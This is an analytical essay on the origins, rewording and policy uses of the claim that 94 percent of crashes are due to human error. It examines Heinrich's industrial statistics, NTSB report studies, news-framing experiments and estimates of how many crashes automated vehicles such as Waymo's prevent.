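A similar statistic for industrial accidents appeared decades before the 94 percent figure. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurance company Travelers, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts and 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and called the other 2 percent unpreventable. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) traces these numbers through the book's four editions. Heinrich said he had used 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 cases from the records of plant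 owners.

The three shares add up to 100 because Heinrich allowed only one cause per accident. He wrote that he had assigned each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, and "in no case" to both. He also recommended roughly the stop rule that Rasmussen described, advising investigators to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause".

Nobody can check how Heinrich coded the cases. Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, who wrote a fifth edition of his book, had to rely on the earlier editions, and later attempts to find the research failed. The files also may not have contained enough information to support such figures. Manuele, a safety consultant, examined insurance claim reports later in the century and found that they rarely had a place to enter causes.

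Pennsylvania's figures show how much Heinrich's rule mattered. In a study of 91,773 injury cases reported there in 1953, unsafe acts accounted for 93 percent of the nonfatal injuries and hazardous conditions for 92 percent. For deaths, the shares were 97 and 94 percent. A campaigner for safer machinery could have said that 94 percent of workplace deaths were due to hazardous conditions, with as much justification as anyone who quotes the road figure. By 1960 both shares for nonfatal injuries in manufacturing had passed 98 percent, which suggests that the people filling in the forms listed one of each almost automatically. Counting both causes avoids Heinrich's forced choice, but it doesn't help a factory owner decide what to fix first.

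Other studies of accidents at work also blamed the workers. Dekker recounts in *Employees* that the Oxford psychologist Vernon studied 50,000 injuries before the Second World War and concluded that they depended mainly on carelessness and lack of attention. Investigation panels in Hong Kong's public hospitals identified root causes, about 46 percent of which *Our first review* classed as staff behavior, such as lapses of concentration. The reviewers took this as a sign that the panels had missed problems with equipment, workload and the design of the work.

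Findings of human error probably persist partly because they are convenient. Manuele points out that retraining a worker is easier for a supervisor than correcting the system in which the worker made the mistake. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a critic of Heinrich recalls an insurance broker who told managers in a sales pitch that unsafe acts cause 85 to 95 percent of accidents. The critic worried that such claims let senior management avoid responsibility.

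### Do investigators really stop there?

Richard Holden, in *People or Systems? To Blame Is Human. The Fix Is to Engineer* (2009), found that 26 of 27 US transport accident investigations, or 96 percent, cited human causes. This figure includes every investigation that cited a human cause, regardless of how many other causes it listed, so it doesn't show that investigators stopped looking once they had found someone to blame.

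Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, tested that accusation directly. They took all 114 major accident reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport disasters, adopted from 1996 to 2004. Working separately, they sorted every cause and contributing factor in the reports into categories. Their results for individuals and organizations were as follows, with the two analysts' figures side by side:

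| What the two analysts counted | Individuals | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that cite them | 59% and 67% | 77% and 83% |
| Share of all causes cited | 31% and 32% | 50% and 49% |
| Share of reports that cite them without citing the other | 14% and 13% | 35% and 29% |

The NTSB's investigators evidently kept looking after they found someone to blame. Of the 21 highway reports, neither analyst found any that cited individuals without also citing a company or a regulator. Holloway and Johnson concluded that we should be skeptical of claims that replacing human operators would, by itself, substantially reduce accidents.

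As Holloway and Johnson acknowledge, their result applies only to the investigations they studied. The NTSB examines few highway crashes in such depth, and the two they describe involved a long-distance bus and a truck that hit a school bus. When a professional driver crashes, investigators can also examine the company. A commuter in her own car usually has no employer whose supervision could have failed, and the investigator may have an hour at the roadside rather than a year.

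The gap between Holden's 96 percent and these figures may come partly from how "human" is defined. Holloway and Johnson counted managers' and regulators' failures under organizations, but people commit those too. If we add the reports that cite only organizations to those that cite individuals, more than 90 percent of the 114 reports have a human cause by either analyst's count. The same reports could support a headline figure of 14 percent or of more than 90 percent.

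Even these two careful analysts sometimes disagreed about what counted as an error. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the school bus crash as the truck driver's "inability to stop" because of poorly maintained and inadequately inspected brakes. One analyst coded this as human error, poor maintenance and a company failure. The other saw no error by the driver and coded the causes as maintenance and regulation.

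### Behavior can change, and "the system" can end a search too

The human share can still be accurate. Nearly every crash involves a driver, drivers do fall asleep and drink, and laws can change what they do. In 1967 Britain set a legal limit for alcohol in drivers' blood, which police enforced with roadside breath tests. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, in *Law, Science, and Accidents* (1973), found that casualties fell sharply, with the drop concentrated in the hours when people drink. The effect later faded, and Ross thought this was because drivers had realized how unlikely they were to be tested. This fits the British psychologist James Reason's explanation in *The Human Contribution* that rule-breaking becomes routine where people are rarely punished for it or rewarded for complying.

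Seat belts are another success. In the United States, belt use rose from about 14 percent in the early 1980s to about 90 percent, largely because states made belts compulsory. Not wearing a belt hardly ever causes a crash, but it makes the injuries worse. Even an accurate table of crash causes would therefore not have shown that wearing a belt was one of the most useful changes drivers could make.

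Critics who reject a high human share can also stop looking for causes too early. Manuele rejects Heinrich's 88 percent but endorses a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming that attributes 85 percent of the problems in any operation to the system and 15 percent to the worker. He says his own review of more than 1,700 incident reports led him to a comparable conclusion, yet he judged the information about causes inadequate in roughly 80 percent of them. Like Heinrich's figures, Deming's divide a single total between two causes that usually act together, and they have no better data behind them. "Poor safety culture" can satisfy Rasmussen's stop rule as easily as "driver error" does, since it is a familiar explanation with a well-known remedy.

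Some health care workers interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* similarly worried that systems thinking might not adequately account for human error. This worry was more common among clinicians and managers who did not carry out investigations. Everyone in the study still considered investigations of the system more reliable and thorough than the older search for a root cause.

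### Should investigators drop the category?

Dekker and Woods reject "human error" as an explanation. Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) attacks the "bad apple theory", the idea that an organization becomes safe by getting rid of its careless people, and denies that accidents have a root or primary cause. On this view, people attach the label "human error" afterward to actions that made sense at the time, and an inquiry should start from that label rather than end with it.

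Reason kept the term "human error." In *Human Error* (1990), he defined an error by the person's own intentions, roughly as a planned action that fails to achieve its goal for reasons other than chance. David Shinar, a member of the Indiana team, has also defended studying the causes of crashes, including human ones, as a way to help choose countermeasures.

The objection about hindsight works well against codes such as "too fast for conditions", because often the main evidence that the speed was too high is that the car crashed. It works less well against slips. A driver who presses the accelerator when she means to brake has made an error by her own standards, even if the road is empty and nothing happens. But Reason's definition of error does not fit everything in the survey's driver category, which also includes heart attacks and deliberate speeding. A heart attack is not a failed plan,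 and a driver who speeds on purpose has done what he planned. Reason calls deliberate rule-breaking a violation and treats it separately.

Rasmussen's complaint was more practical. He wrote that researchers had put considerable resources into defining and classifying errors but still had no databases of human error. The Indiana results support him to some extent, since technicians and specialists agreed on only 30 percent of drivers' direct errors. But two investigators should easily agree on whether a driver was drunk, because a blood test can establish it. The complaint therefore applies much more to judgments about attention or decisions than to faults that can be measured.

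A finding of human error need not end an investigation. In the NTSB reports, investigators named individuals in most cases and usually named organizations as well. The label is more likely to end the inquiry when a form allows only one answer, and replacing "driver" with "system" on such a form would hide different information.

The best argument for keeping some categories of error is that different errors need different remedies. A driver who presses the wrong pedal by a slip already knows which pedal is which, so more training won't help much, but changing the pedals might. A violation may call for enforcement or a better rule. Reason gives the example of a city park where people ignore the planned paths and wear muddy tracks across the grass, because the tracks are the shortest way from the bus stop to the underground station. Although the walkers cause the mud, the obvious remedy is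 to pave the tracks.

Dekker would presumably recommend the same thing, so the two camps are closer in practice than in their slogans. They differ more about whether to keep counting errors. If investigators wrote "system" for every crash, a transport ministry could not learn from their reports how many drivers had been drunk. It could not learn this from "human error" either, because that category also includes drivers who had heart attacks or could not see past a truck.

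## How did the figure become a claim about cause, and what was it used for?

The statisticians who reported the national crash survey took care not to call a critical reason a cause, as did their colleagues for some years. Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided any mention of causation. He also noticed that the 2008 report never states the 93 percent figure, "probably intentionally", although anyone can work it out from the totals. Officials changed the wording a word or two at a time until, nine years after the report, a federal policy on self-driving cars called human error the "root cause" of fatal crashes.

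### How the wording changed

According to Smith, officials usually say that "human error is the critical reason for 93% of crashes". This keeps the technical term "critical reason" but changes "driver" to "human". In a speech that NHTSA (2013) published, David Strickland, then head of the agency, said that 90 percent of all crashes "involve an element of human error". His looser wording means only that human error played some part, which the Indiana team's figure of 92.6 percent supports reasonably well.

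NHTSA's 2015 fact sheet raised the figure to 94 percent. It also contains the disclaimer, but only in the body. The summary at the top gives the figure and describes the critical reason as "the last event in the crash causal chain", while the body has the weaker "often the last failure". Anyone who read only the summary saw the number and the word "causal" without the disclaimer.

Mark Rosekind, a later head of the agency, described the figure in at least three ways in 2016. In January, according to *The 94% number* (Kilcarr, 2016), he said a "human mistake" was the "critical factor" in 94 percent of fatal crashes. In a March speech published by NHTSA (2016), he went back to "critical reason" but still applied the figure to fatal crashes. In July, according to NHTSA's transcript of his symposium remarks, he described the 94 percent as the share of all crashes that could be traced to "a human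 choice or error".

The word "fatal" changed the claim more than it seems to. Fewer than 2 percent of the crashes in the survey killed anyone, so the fact sheet could not show whether the share of fatal crashes attributed to drivers was higher or lower than 94 percent.

The U.S. Department of Transportation still used the language of cause in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, its 2017 federal policy on self-driving cars. It called human error the "major factor" in 94 percent of all fatal crashes and promised that automation would address their "root cause". A root cause normally means something near the start of a chain of events, but the driver's mistake had been recorded as the critical reason, which is usually the last event in the chain.

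The version that became famous appeared on NHTSA's own web page, which said that 94 percent of serious crashes are "due to" human error. The page called this "one critical and tragic fact", applying "critical" to the statistic instead of the reason for a crash. It also added the word "serious", although about half the crashes in the survey caused no more than a possible injury, and it left out the disclaimer. The agency put the cost of crashes in 2010 at $242 billion in economic activity and another $594 billion in lost life and quality of life, and suggested that eliminating the vast majority of crashes could erase these costs. It was now using the 94 percent figure as the share of crashes that could be prevented.

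In January 2018 Elaine Chao, the Transportation Secretary, told Fox Business that "94 percent of accidents occur because of human error". Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* collects many such quotations and shows how the claim then spread through the states. In December 2019 the association of state transportation departments posted on Facebook that "according to NHTSA", human error causes 94 percent of crashes. NHTSA's statisticians had expressly declined to say that, though NHTSA's website came close. When the article's writer challenged Ohio's transportation department, its spokesman replied with several links showing NHTSA using the figure in the same way.

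Speakers also added examples that made the 94 percent sound like misconduct. Rosekind's were drunk drivers, people who fall asleep at the wheel, someone speeding through a school zone and a man who hit a tree while trying to catch a Pokémon. At a U.S. Senate hearing on automated vehicles (*Senate Hearing 114-659*), a speaker explained the 94 percent as "simply put, driver error", such as distraction, impaired driving and speeding. SAFE (2021), an advocacy group that wanted friendlier rules for self-driving cars, wrote that those three caused most of the crashes in the 94 percent. The fact sheet has no category for alcohol or drugs. Its largest category, "recognition errors", makes up 41 percent of the drivers' critical reasons and combines distraction with ordinary inattention and not looking properly.

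### What engineers did with it

Researchers cited the figure as a finding. Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle*, wrote that the survey had shown that 94 percent of all vehicle crashes in the US were "due to driver error". Their review is about how a car can swerve around an obstacle at speed, so a lower figure would not have affected it.

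A team at Ford went further and used the fact sheet's percentages to set a safety target. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) needed the target to work out how precisely a self-driving car must know its own position. They listed the percentages as the causes of crashes. They reasoned that vehicle faults cause only 2 percent of crashes, so holding the software that replaces the driver to the same standard would make roads roughly a hundred times safer.

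The percentages don't support a hundredfold improvement. If crashes attributed to drivers fell from 94 in every 100 to 2 and nothing else changed, 8 crashes would remain, because vehicle faults, the environment and unknown reasons would still account for 2 each. That is an improvement of about 12 times. Even if drivers caused no crashes, 6 would remain, an improvement of about 17 times.

The target does not really depend on this step, because Reid and colleagues also took it from commercial aviation. Airlines had 2.5 deaths per 10 billion vehicle miles, against 118 on the roads. (That makes flying 47 times safer, which the paper treats as about a hundred.) The 2 percent matters more a little later, when the team asks whether the rest of the car is already reliable enough. They allowed vehicle systems one failure per 100 million miles and estimated the current rate like this:

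5.8 million crashes ÷ 3.006 trillion miles × 2% ≈ 3.8 failures per 100 million miles

They concluded that the target was probably within reach, if carmakers had not reached it already. The calculation gives 3.8 failures per 100 million miles with the 2 percent figure and about 24 with the Indiana study's 12.6 percent. Cars have improved since the 1970s, so 24 is surely too high for a modern one. But 3.8 is probably too low, because the 2 percent leaves out every worn tire or weak brake in a crash that a researcher attributed to the driver.

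### What people wanted it to support

Most of the people who quoted the figure were arguing for self-driving cars. By August 2016 Strickland had left NHTSA and was counsel to a coalition of Ford, Google, Volvo, Uber and Lyft. "The issue is human error," he told Fortune (2016), before citing the 94 percent figure. *Driven to Safety 2017* (2017), from the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, correctly called human factors the critical reason for 94 percent of crashes, then added that robot cars "remove the human factor". Ohio's office for new transport technology said that human error can drop out of "the crash equation" once automated vehicles join it. A reader of either statement would naturally expect automated vehicles to prevent about 94 percent of crashes.

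But people also used the same number to support different remedies. In a 2013 speech, Strickland used the 90 percent version to introduce three technologies, the first of which was a device that prevents a car from running until people buckle up. At the auto show in 2016, Rosekind said the country needed better driver education. Iowa's transportation department put the figure on the website of its "Zero Fatalities" campaign. In Maine, someone used it to argue for reducing vehicle inspections.

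In March 2021 Maine's legislature considered *An Act To Eliminate the Requirement for an Inspection* (2021), a bill that would have ended compulsory safety inspections for private vehicles less than 20 years old. A Weston resident wrote in support. He told the committee that, according to NHTSA, drivers cause 94 percent of traffic accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, and that there was "no data at all" to suggest that inspections make roads safer. The legislature's file contains his testimony and the full NHTSA fact sheet. On the sheet's second page, the agency warns that nobody inspected the vehicles in detail.

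The argument would have failed even if mechanics had taken every crashed car apart. Where the law requires inspections, a low share of crashes from bad brakes could mean either that brakes hardly matter or that inspectors are catching the bad ones. To tell which, the committee needed to compare crashes among similar cars with and without inspections.

The bill's opponents did not have that comparison either. The Maine State Police testified that about 25 percent of vehicles had failed inspection at one of the state's largest inspection chains over three months, most often for brakes, lights, exhausts, tires and suspension. This shows that many cars in Maine had defects, but not how many would have crashed. An exhaust or light can fail inspection without putting anyone in much danger.

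The Press Herald reported that the committee voted against the bill and several others like it. FastDemocracy (2021), a bill-tracking service, lists the bill as dead from March 30.

### The argument over the number

Critics had been objecting for years. Leah Shahum, who directs the Vision Zero Network, a campaign to end traffic deaths, told Streetsblog USA that the "94 percent myth" draws attention away from dangerous road designs and high speed limits, and that it is "literally killing people". Vice pointed out that few crashes get a thorough investigation, which makes "human error" easy to write down. In December 2021 a group of auto safety organizations wrote to Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg about the figure, which safety advocates were calling an "excuse" for the rise in crashes.

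Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, was the critic who got results. In an interview on January 18, 2022, reported in Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she called NHTSA's continued use of the statistic "dangerous" because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the Department of Transportation. Elsewhere, her examples of "everybody else" were planners, designers, engineers and regulators. She also complained to Streetsblog that once the number was on NHTSA's page about automated vehicles, the industry took it to mean "our car will just fix it".

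State officials who had used the figure defended it mildly. Iowa's director of traffic and safety said his department was "generalizing the results" to give the best estimate of what causes crashes, despite the fact sheet's warning against doing exactly that. Patrick McKenna, president of the association of state transportation departments, had told a Senate committee that over 90 percent of fatal crashes are "a result of human error". He later said he did not mean to assign fault, only to stress everyone's part in preventing deaths. Ohio's spokesman conceded that the number might be incomplete, but added that engineering is "meaningless if drivers don't pay attention".

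Smith calls the claim a "fine place to start", which allows for most of the criticism, but some people take stronger views. When a partner at a law firm shared an article containing the statistic, one commenter called it "propaganda" and another called it "too low", according to Nelson Law's *Statistically Significant*. Smith's list of sources offers the second commenter some support, since it includes a 2001 American study in which drivers' behavior caused or contributed to 99 percent of crashes.

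Both commenters could be right, because they may have been judging different claims. The news report of Homendy's interview describes the statistic as attributing 94 percent of serious crashes "solely" to drivers, a word NHTSA never used. The figure may well be too low for crashes in which human error played some part, but it is far too high for crashes in which nothing else did, since the Indiana team found human factors alone in 57 percent. Homendy told Streetsblog that the share "ain't 94 percent" but didn't offer another number, which would depend on which of these two shares was meant.

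Her complaint about responsibility doesn't depend on a different figure, because a transport department that says drivers cause almost all crashes gives people reason to ask what the department is for.

### The removal, and the Safe System approach

NHTSA responded to Homendy's interview by promising to change the wording, and within days it removed the 94 percent figure from its website. By the end of January, the Department of Transportation had published a National Roadway Safety Strategy based on the Safe System approach, a policy of designing roads, speeds and vehicles so that people's inevitable mistakes do not kill. In the strategy, the department called zero the only acceptable number of road deaths.

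The dates suggest that the policy changed before the department dropped the figure, and that this change made the old sentence on its website embarrassing. When Homendy spoke, the department had already scheduled the strategy for the following week, and President Biden's infrastructure law already promoted the same approach. Homendy argued that the department couldn't hold both positions at once.

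An example in Streetsblog USA shows how little the two are related arithmetically. At night, a driver in a large pickup is doing 40 miles per hour on a road that has a limit of 30 but is wide enough to feel safe at 40. The driver turns a broad corner and kills someone on a badly lit crossing. The critical reason would be the driver's failure to yield. If the city then tightens the corner, lights the crossing and slows the traffic, drivers will still sometimes fail to yield, and an investigator would still attribute those crashes to them, but more of the pedestrians will survive. A country could cut its road deaths almost to nothing this way and still attribute 94 percent of its crashes to drivers.

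The number also stayed in use after its removal. The article that started the law firm's argument appeared on the partner's LinkedIn page later in 2022 and said, in the present tense, that NHTSA "warns" that 94 percent of serious crashes are "directly linked" to human error.

### Did the figure change anyone's mind?

These examples show what people said when they were arguing for something. Evidence that the figure persuaded anybody is much harder to find, and in some cases the figure plainly made little difference. Maine kept its inspections. Ford's engineers would have reached the same safety target from the aviation figures alone. NHTSA was promoting automated vehicles before the 94 percent figure existed. The Associated Press (2012) reported in October 2012 that the government was about to start a research program on them, and Strickland said the agency had already held extensive talks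 with carmakers and Google. He was using "about 90 percent" at the time.

The best evidence that the figure strongly influenced policy comes from Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA. In July 2016 he told an audience that two numbers, the year's 35,200 road deaths and the 94 percent figure, "explain exactly why" the agency was so keen on automated vehicles. His account of his agency's reasons deserves some weight, but he was speaking to the people who were building the vehicles, and the figure may have been mainly a good way to present the policy rather than the reason for it. People have also used the same figure to support self-driving cars, driver education and fewer inspections, which suggests that they had probably chosen their remedy before citing it.

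In a well-known 2019 study, Tara Goddard and colleagues at Texas A&M, Rutgers and elsewhere tested how the wording of crash news affects readers. Each of 999 people read one of three short news stories about an invented crash in which a driver kills a man crossing Main Street. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, reproduces the materials.

The first story imitates ordinary coverage by calling the crash an accident, making the pedestrian the subject of the sentences ("struck by a car") and mentioning his dark clothing. The second makes the driver the subject, calls the event a crash and leaves out the clothes. The third keeps those changes and adds that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death of the year, that three people had died on that stretch of road, and that it has fast traffic and too few streetlights. Readers then divided the blame,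 chose a punishment and rated ways to make the road safer.

According to BikePGH, blame for the victim fell by 30 percent when the story focused on the driver. Adding context shifted blame toward the road. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, an account from Rutgers, reports that it also made readers more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design.

A German version with 1,537 readers, von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, found effects in the same direction, but smaller ones for wording alone:

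| | Usual wording | Driver-focused | Driver-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame given to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Blame given to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Blame given to anything else | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's license | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a "safe walking" campaign | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
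| Support a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changing the wording reduced the pedestrian's share of the blame by 4.5 points, or about a tenth. The shift was larger in the version with context, which added that there was no pedestrian crossing and that drivers often broke the speed limit there, and removed the statement that the driver had "overlooked" the man. Someone who blames the driver more after learning that people speed on that street is responding to information, not just to wording. The American study has the same problem, because only one version mentions the dark clothing.

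The evidence on remedies is weaker than the evidence on blame. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola conclude that context increases support for structural measures, but support for street design rose only from 66.9 to 72.6 percent, which was not statistically significant in their own test. Support for police checks did rise significantly, and so did the wish to take away the driver's license. The second increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that context turns readers from punishing individuals to fixing the system.

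Neither experiment can show how the claim that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error" affects people. No participant read that sentence or any other statistic about causes. The participants were members of the public, not officials with budgets, and they answered immediately after reading about a single death. The stories also mostly shifted blame between a driver and a pedestrian, and a mistake by either would be a human error. German readers of the ordinary story assigned the driver and pedestrian a combined 92.4 percent of the blame, compared with 92.5 percent among readers of the driver-focused story and 88.0 percent among those who also got the context.

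The closeness to the famous figure is a coincidence, but these readers followed a rule much like the fact sheet's, since their answers had to add up to 100 percent. They blamed people for most crashes without a government agency telling them to. That makes it harder to credit the 94 percent figure with creating the belief, although it may have made the belief more respectable. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show some people the sentence from NHTSA's website, others the same sentence with its disclaimer, and others no statistic, then ask them all whether they would rather spend money on driver training, road design or self-driving cars.

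## How many crashes are prevented when no human drives?

The best evidence comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. Insurance researchers found that its cars crashed 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers in four American cities, and Waymo itself reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Before driverless cars had covered enough miles for such comparisons, researchers reclassified old crashes or replayed them in a simulator to estimate what fraction could be prevented. Their estimates range from 33 to 100 percent, mainly because they made different assumptions about what would replace the human driver and counted different crashes.

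### "About a third"

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers finance, went back to the national survey behind the 94 percent figure. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used all the driver-related factors in more than 5,000 crashes, not just the critical reasons, and sorted them into five classes:

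| Class of driver factor | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other class | Distraction, blocked view | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal maneuvers | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive maneuver | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another car's speed | 17% |

The bottom three rows leave out crashes already counted in the top two. Those three rows add up to 81 percent, more than the 67 percent of crashes that remain, because many crashes had more than one kind of error.

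The researchers then imagined that every car on the road drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. Such cars would never be drunk or distracted, so they would prevent the 23 percent and the 10 percent. IIHS said in its press release *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". The estimate is therefore the share of crashes that cars would prevent if they noticed everything but still sped, tailgated and misjudged gaps as often as people do.

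The estimate also depends on files in which similar crashes could be coded in opposite ways. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a Toyota Camry with no tread on its rear tires that ran through standing water on a downhill curve, spun and hit a utility pole. The survey's researcher coded the tires as the critical reason and "too fast for conditions" as an associated factor, the reverse of the coding for the pickup with nearly bald tires. Better perception alone might not have prevented the Camry's crash. A self-driving car would also have had to slow down for the water, or its owner would have had to replace the tires.

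On the day of the press release, PAVE (2020), a coalition of self-driving companies and other groups that included Waymo and Ford, objected that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It added the 38 percent of crashes the study attributed to those behaviors to the 34 percent that much of the early coverage had reported as preventable, and concluded that automation would prevent 72 percent of crashes.

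PAVE had a point about the assumption, but the way it added the percentages was unsound. A speeding driver may also have misjudged a gap or swerved the wrong way, and obeying the limit would not have prevented every such crash. The 38 percent may also count some crashes twice, since it adds 23 percent for speeding to 15 percent for illegal maneuvers. Adding two less common planning and deciding factors brings the total to 44 percent, but only 41 percent of crashes had any such factor, so some had more than one.

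### How the condition disappeared

Most headlines left out the condition on the IIHS estimate. Reuters reported in *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) that automated cars were no better equipped than people to deal with the mistakes behind the remaining crashes. IIHS had presented that as a limitation that designers could avoid. Other outlets changed "could" to "will", as in Carsales' *Self-driving cars will only prevent a third of all crashes* and Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*.

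Critics of the study also dropped the condition. Templeton (2020), in *IIHS is wrong in claim that only 1/3rd of crashes can be prevented*, attacked a claim that IIHS had not made. According to PAVE, IIHS held that automation would prevent only 34 percent of current "road deaths", although the study was about crashes, few of them fatal. Mueller's own slides omit the condition in a table row that reads "Crashes preventable by AVs 33", though a later slide includes it.

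Some reporters were more careful. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* stated the condition and asked whether avoiding these errors wasn't exactly what developers were trying to do. PAVE had made the same point more bluntly, comparing the finding to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". Jessica Cicchino, one of the study's authors, might have agreed. In a Reuters story that Awesome Capital (2020) reposted, she said the goal was to show that self-driving cars would not bring massive safety benefits unless developers dealt with the other errors.

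### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested the company's actual software on real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' speeds and paths without knowing that Waymo was the client.

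The team replaced one vehicle at a time with a simulated Waymo car. It could not replace motorcycles, heavy trucks or pedestrians, and it excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes and 91 simulations. The Waymo car replaced the "initiator", whose unexpected move led to the crash, in 52 simulations and the "responder", who had to react, in the other 39.

If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo car that kept to the limit might arrive late and miss the collision by luck. The team therefore shifted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle took no evasive action. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

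| Role of the Waymo car | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three crashes that were unchanged, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car hit those vehicles at speeds 19 to 66 percent lower than the human driver had, but in one case the estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48 to 37 percent.

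The perfect score for initiators is unsurprising, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough of a gap, and Waymo designs its software not to do these things. The responder results are more informative because the software had to cope with someone else's mistake.

But the human drivers in this comparison had all been in fatal crashes, which other drivers might have avoided. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore compared the software with a model of a sober driver watching the road. Across 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes, the software removed 93 percent of the serious-injury risk, compared with 84 percent for the model. An alert human would apparently have achieved most of the software's benefit once a conflict had begun.

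Scanlon and colleagues also note that the 2021 simulations used the sensors' average performance, mostly left out other traffic that might have blocked the car's view, and included only dry roads. A more basic problem is that the simulations replayed only crashes that humans had had, so they can show how many crashes the software would prevent but not how many it would add.

The right denominator is also unclear. Replacing one vehicle or the other avoided between 65 and 71 of the 72 crashes tested, which is 61 to 66 percent of all 107. The count is a range because replacing the initiator avoided 52 crashes, but the other 20 had only a responder to replace, and the published results don't show exactly how many of the seven failures were among them. Nobody tested the remaining 35 crashes, so the true share for the city could be lower or higher.

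In its announcement, *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo said its car had avoided or mitigated "100% of crashes" except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo also wrote that because "94% of crashes involve human error," it had an opportunity to improve safety by replacing the driver, and that the study helped validate this belief. The study does support the idea that replacing the driver could improve safety, but it is not evidence for the 94 percent figure, because the team chose its crashes by place and outcome and never measured what share of crashes involve human error.

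### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

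| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These numbers include crashes that other drivers caused, on both sides of the comparison. Unlike the simulation, they also include any crashes that automation added.

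The 95 percent reduction is based on only three crashes. If we treat the expected 58 as exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks a case "unknown" when it has not obtained the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90 percent. The interval for all injuries is much narrower, from about 79 to 85 percent.

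Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark, the human crash rate that Waymo's record is compared with. Waymo calculates that rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. That estimate may not fit these cities, but removing it would only lower the reduction from 82 to about 74 percent.

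The crashes that remain are mostly of a different kind from those prevented. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. This fits the Chandler simulations, in which the car could not avoid being hit from behind.

### The insurance institute's count

IIHS made its own comparison, which matters because Waymo has an interest in the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. The study still relied on Waymo for its mileage, which no law requires companies to publish. Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, so the study gives no crash rate for them.

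The reports include scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They reduced 1,692 records to 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, and judged 159 of those to be definitely or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver:

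| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
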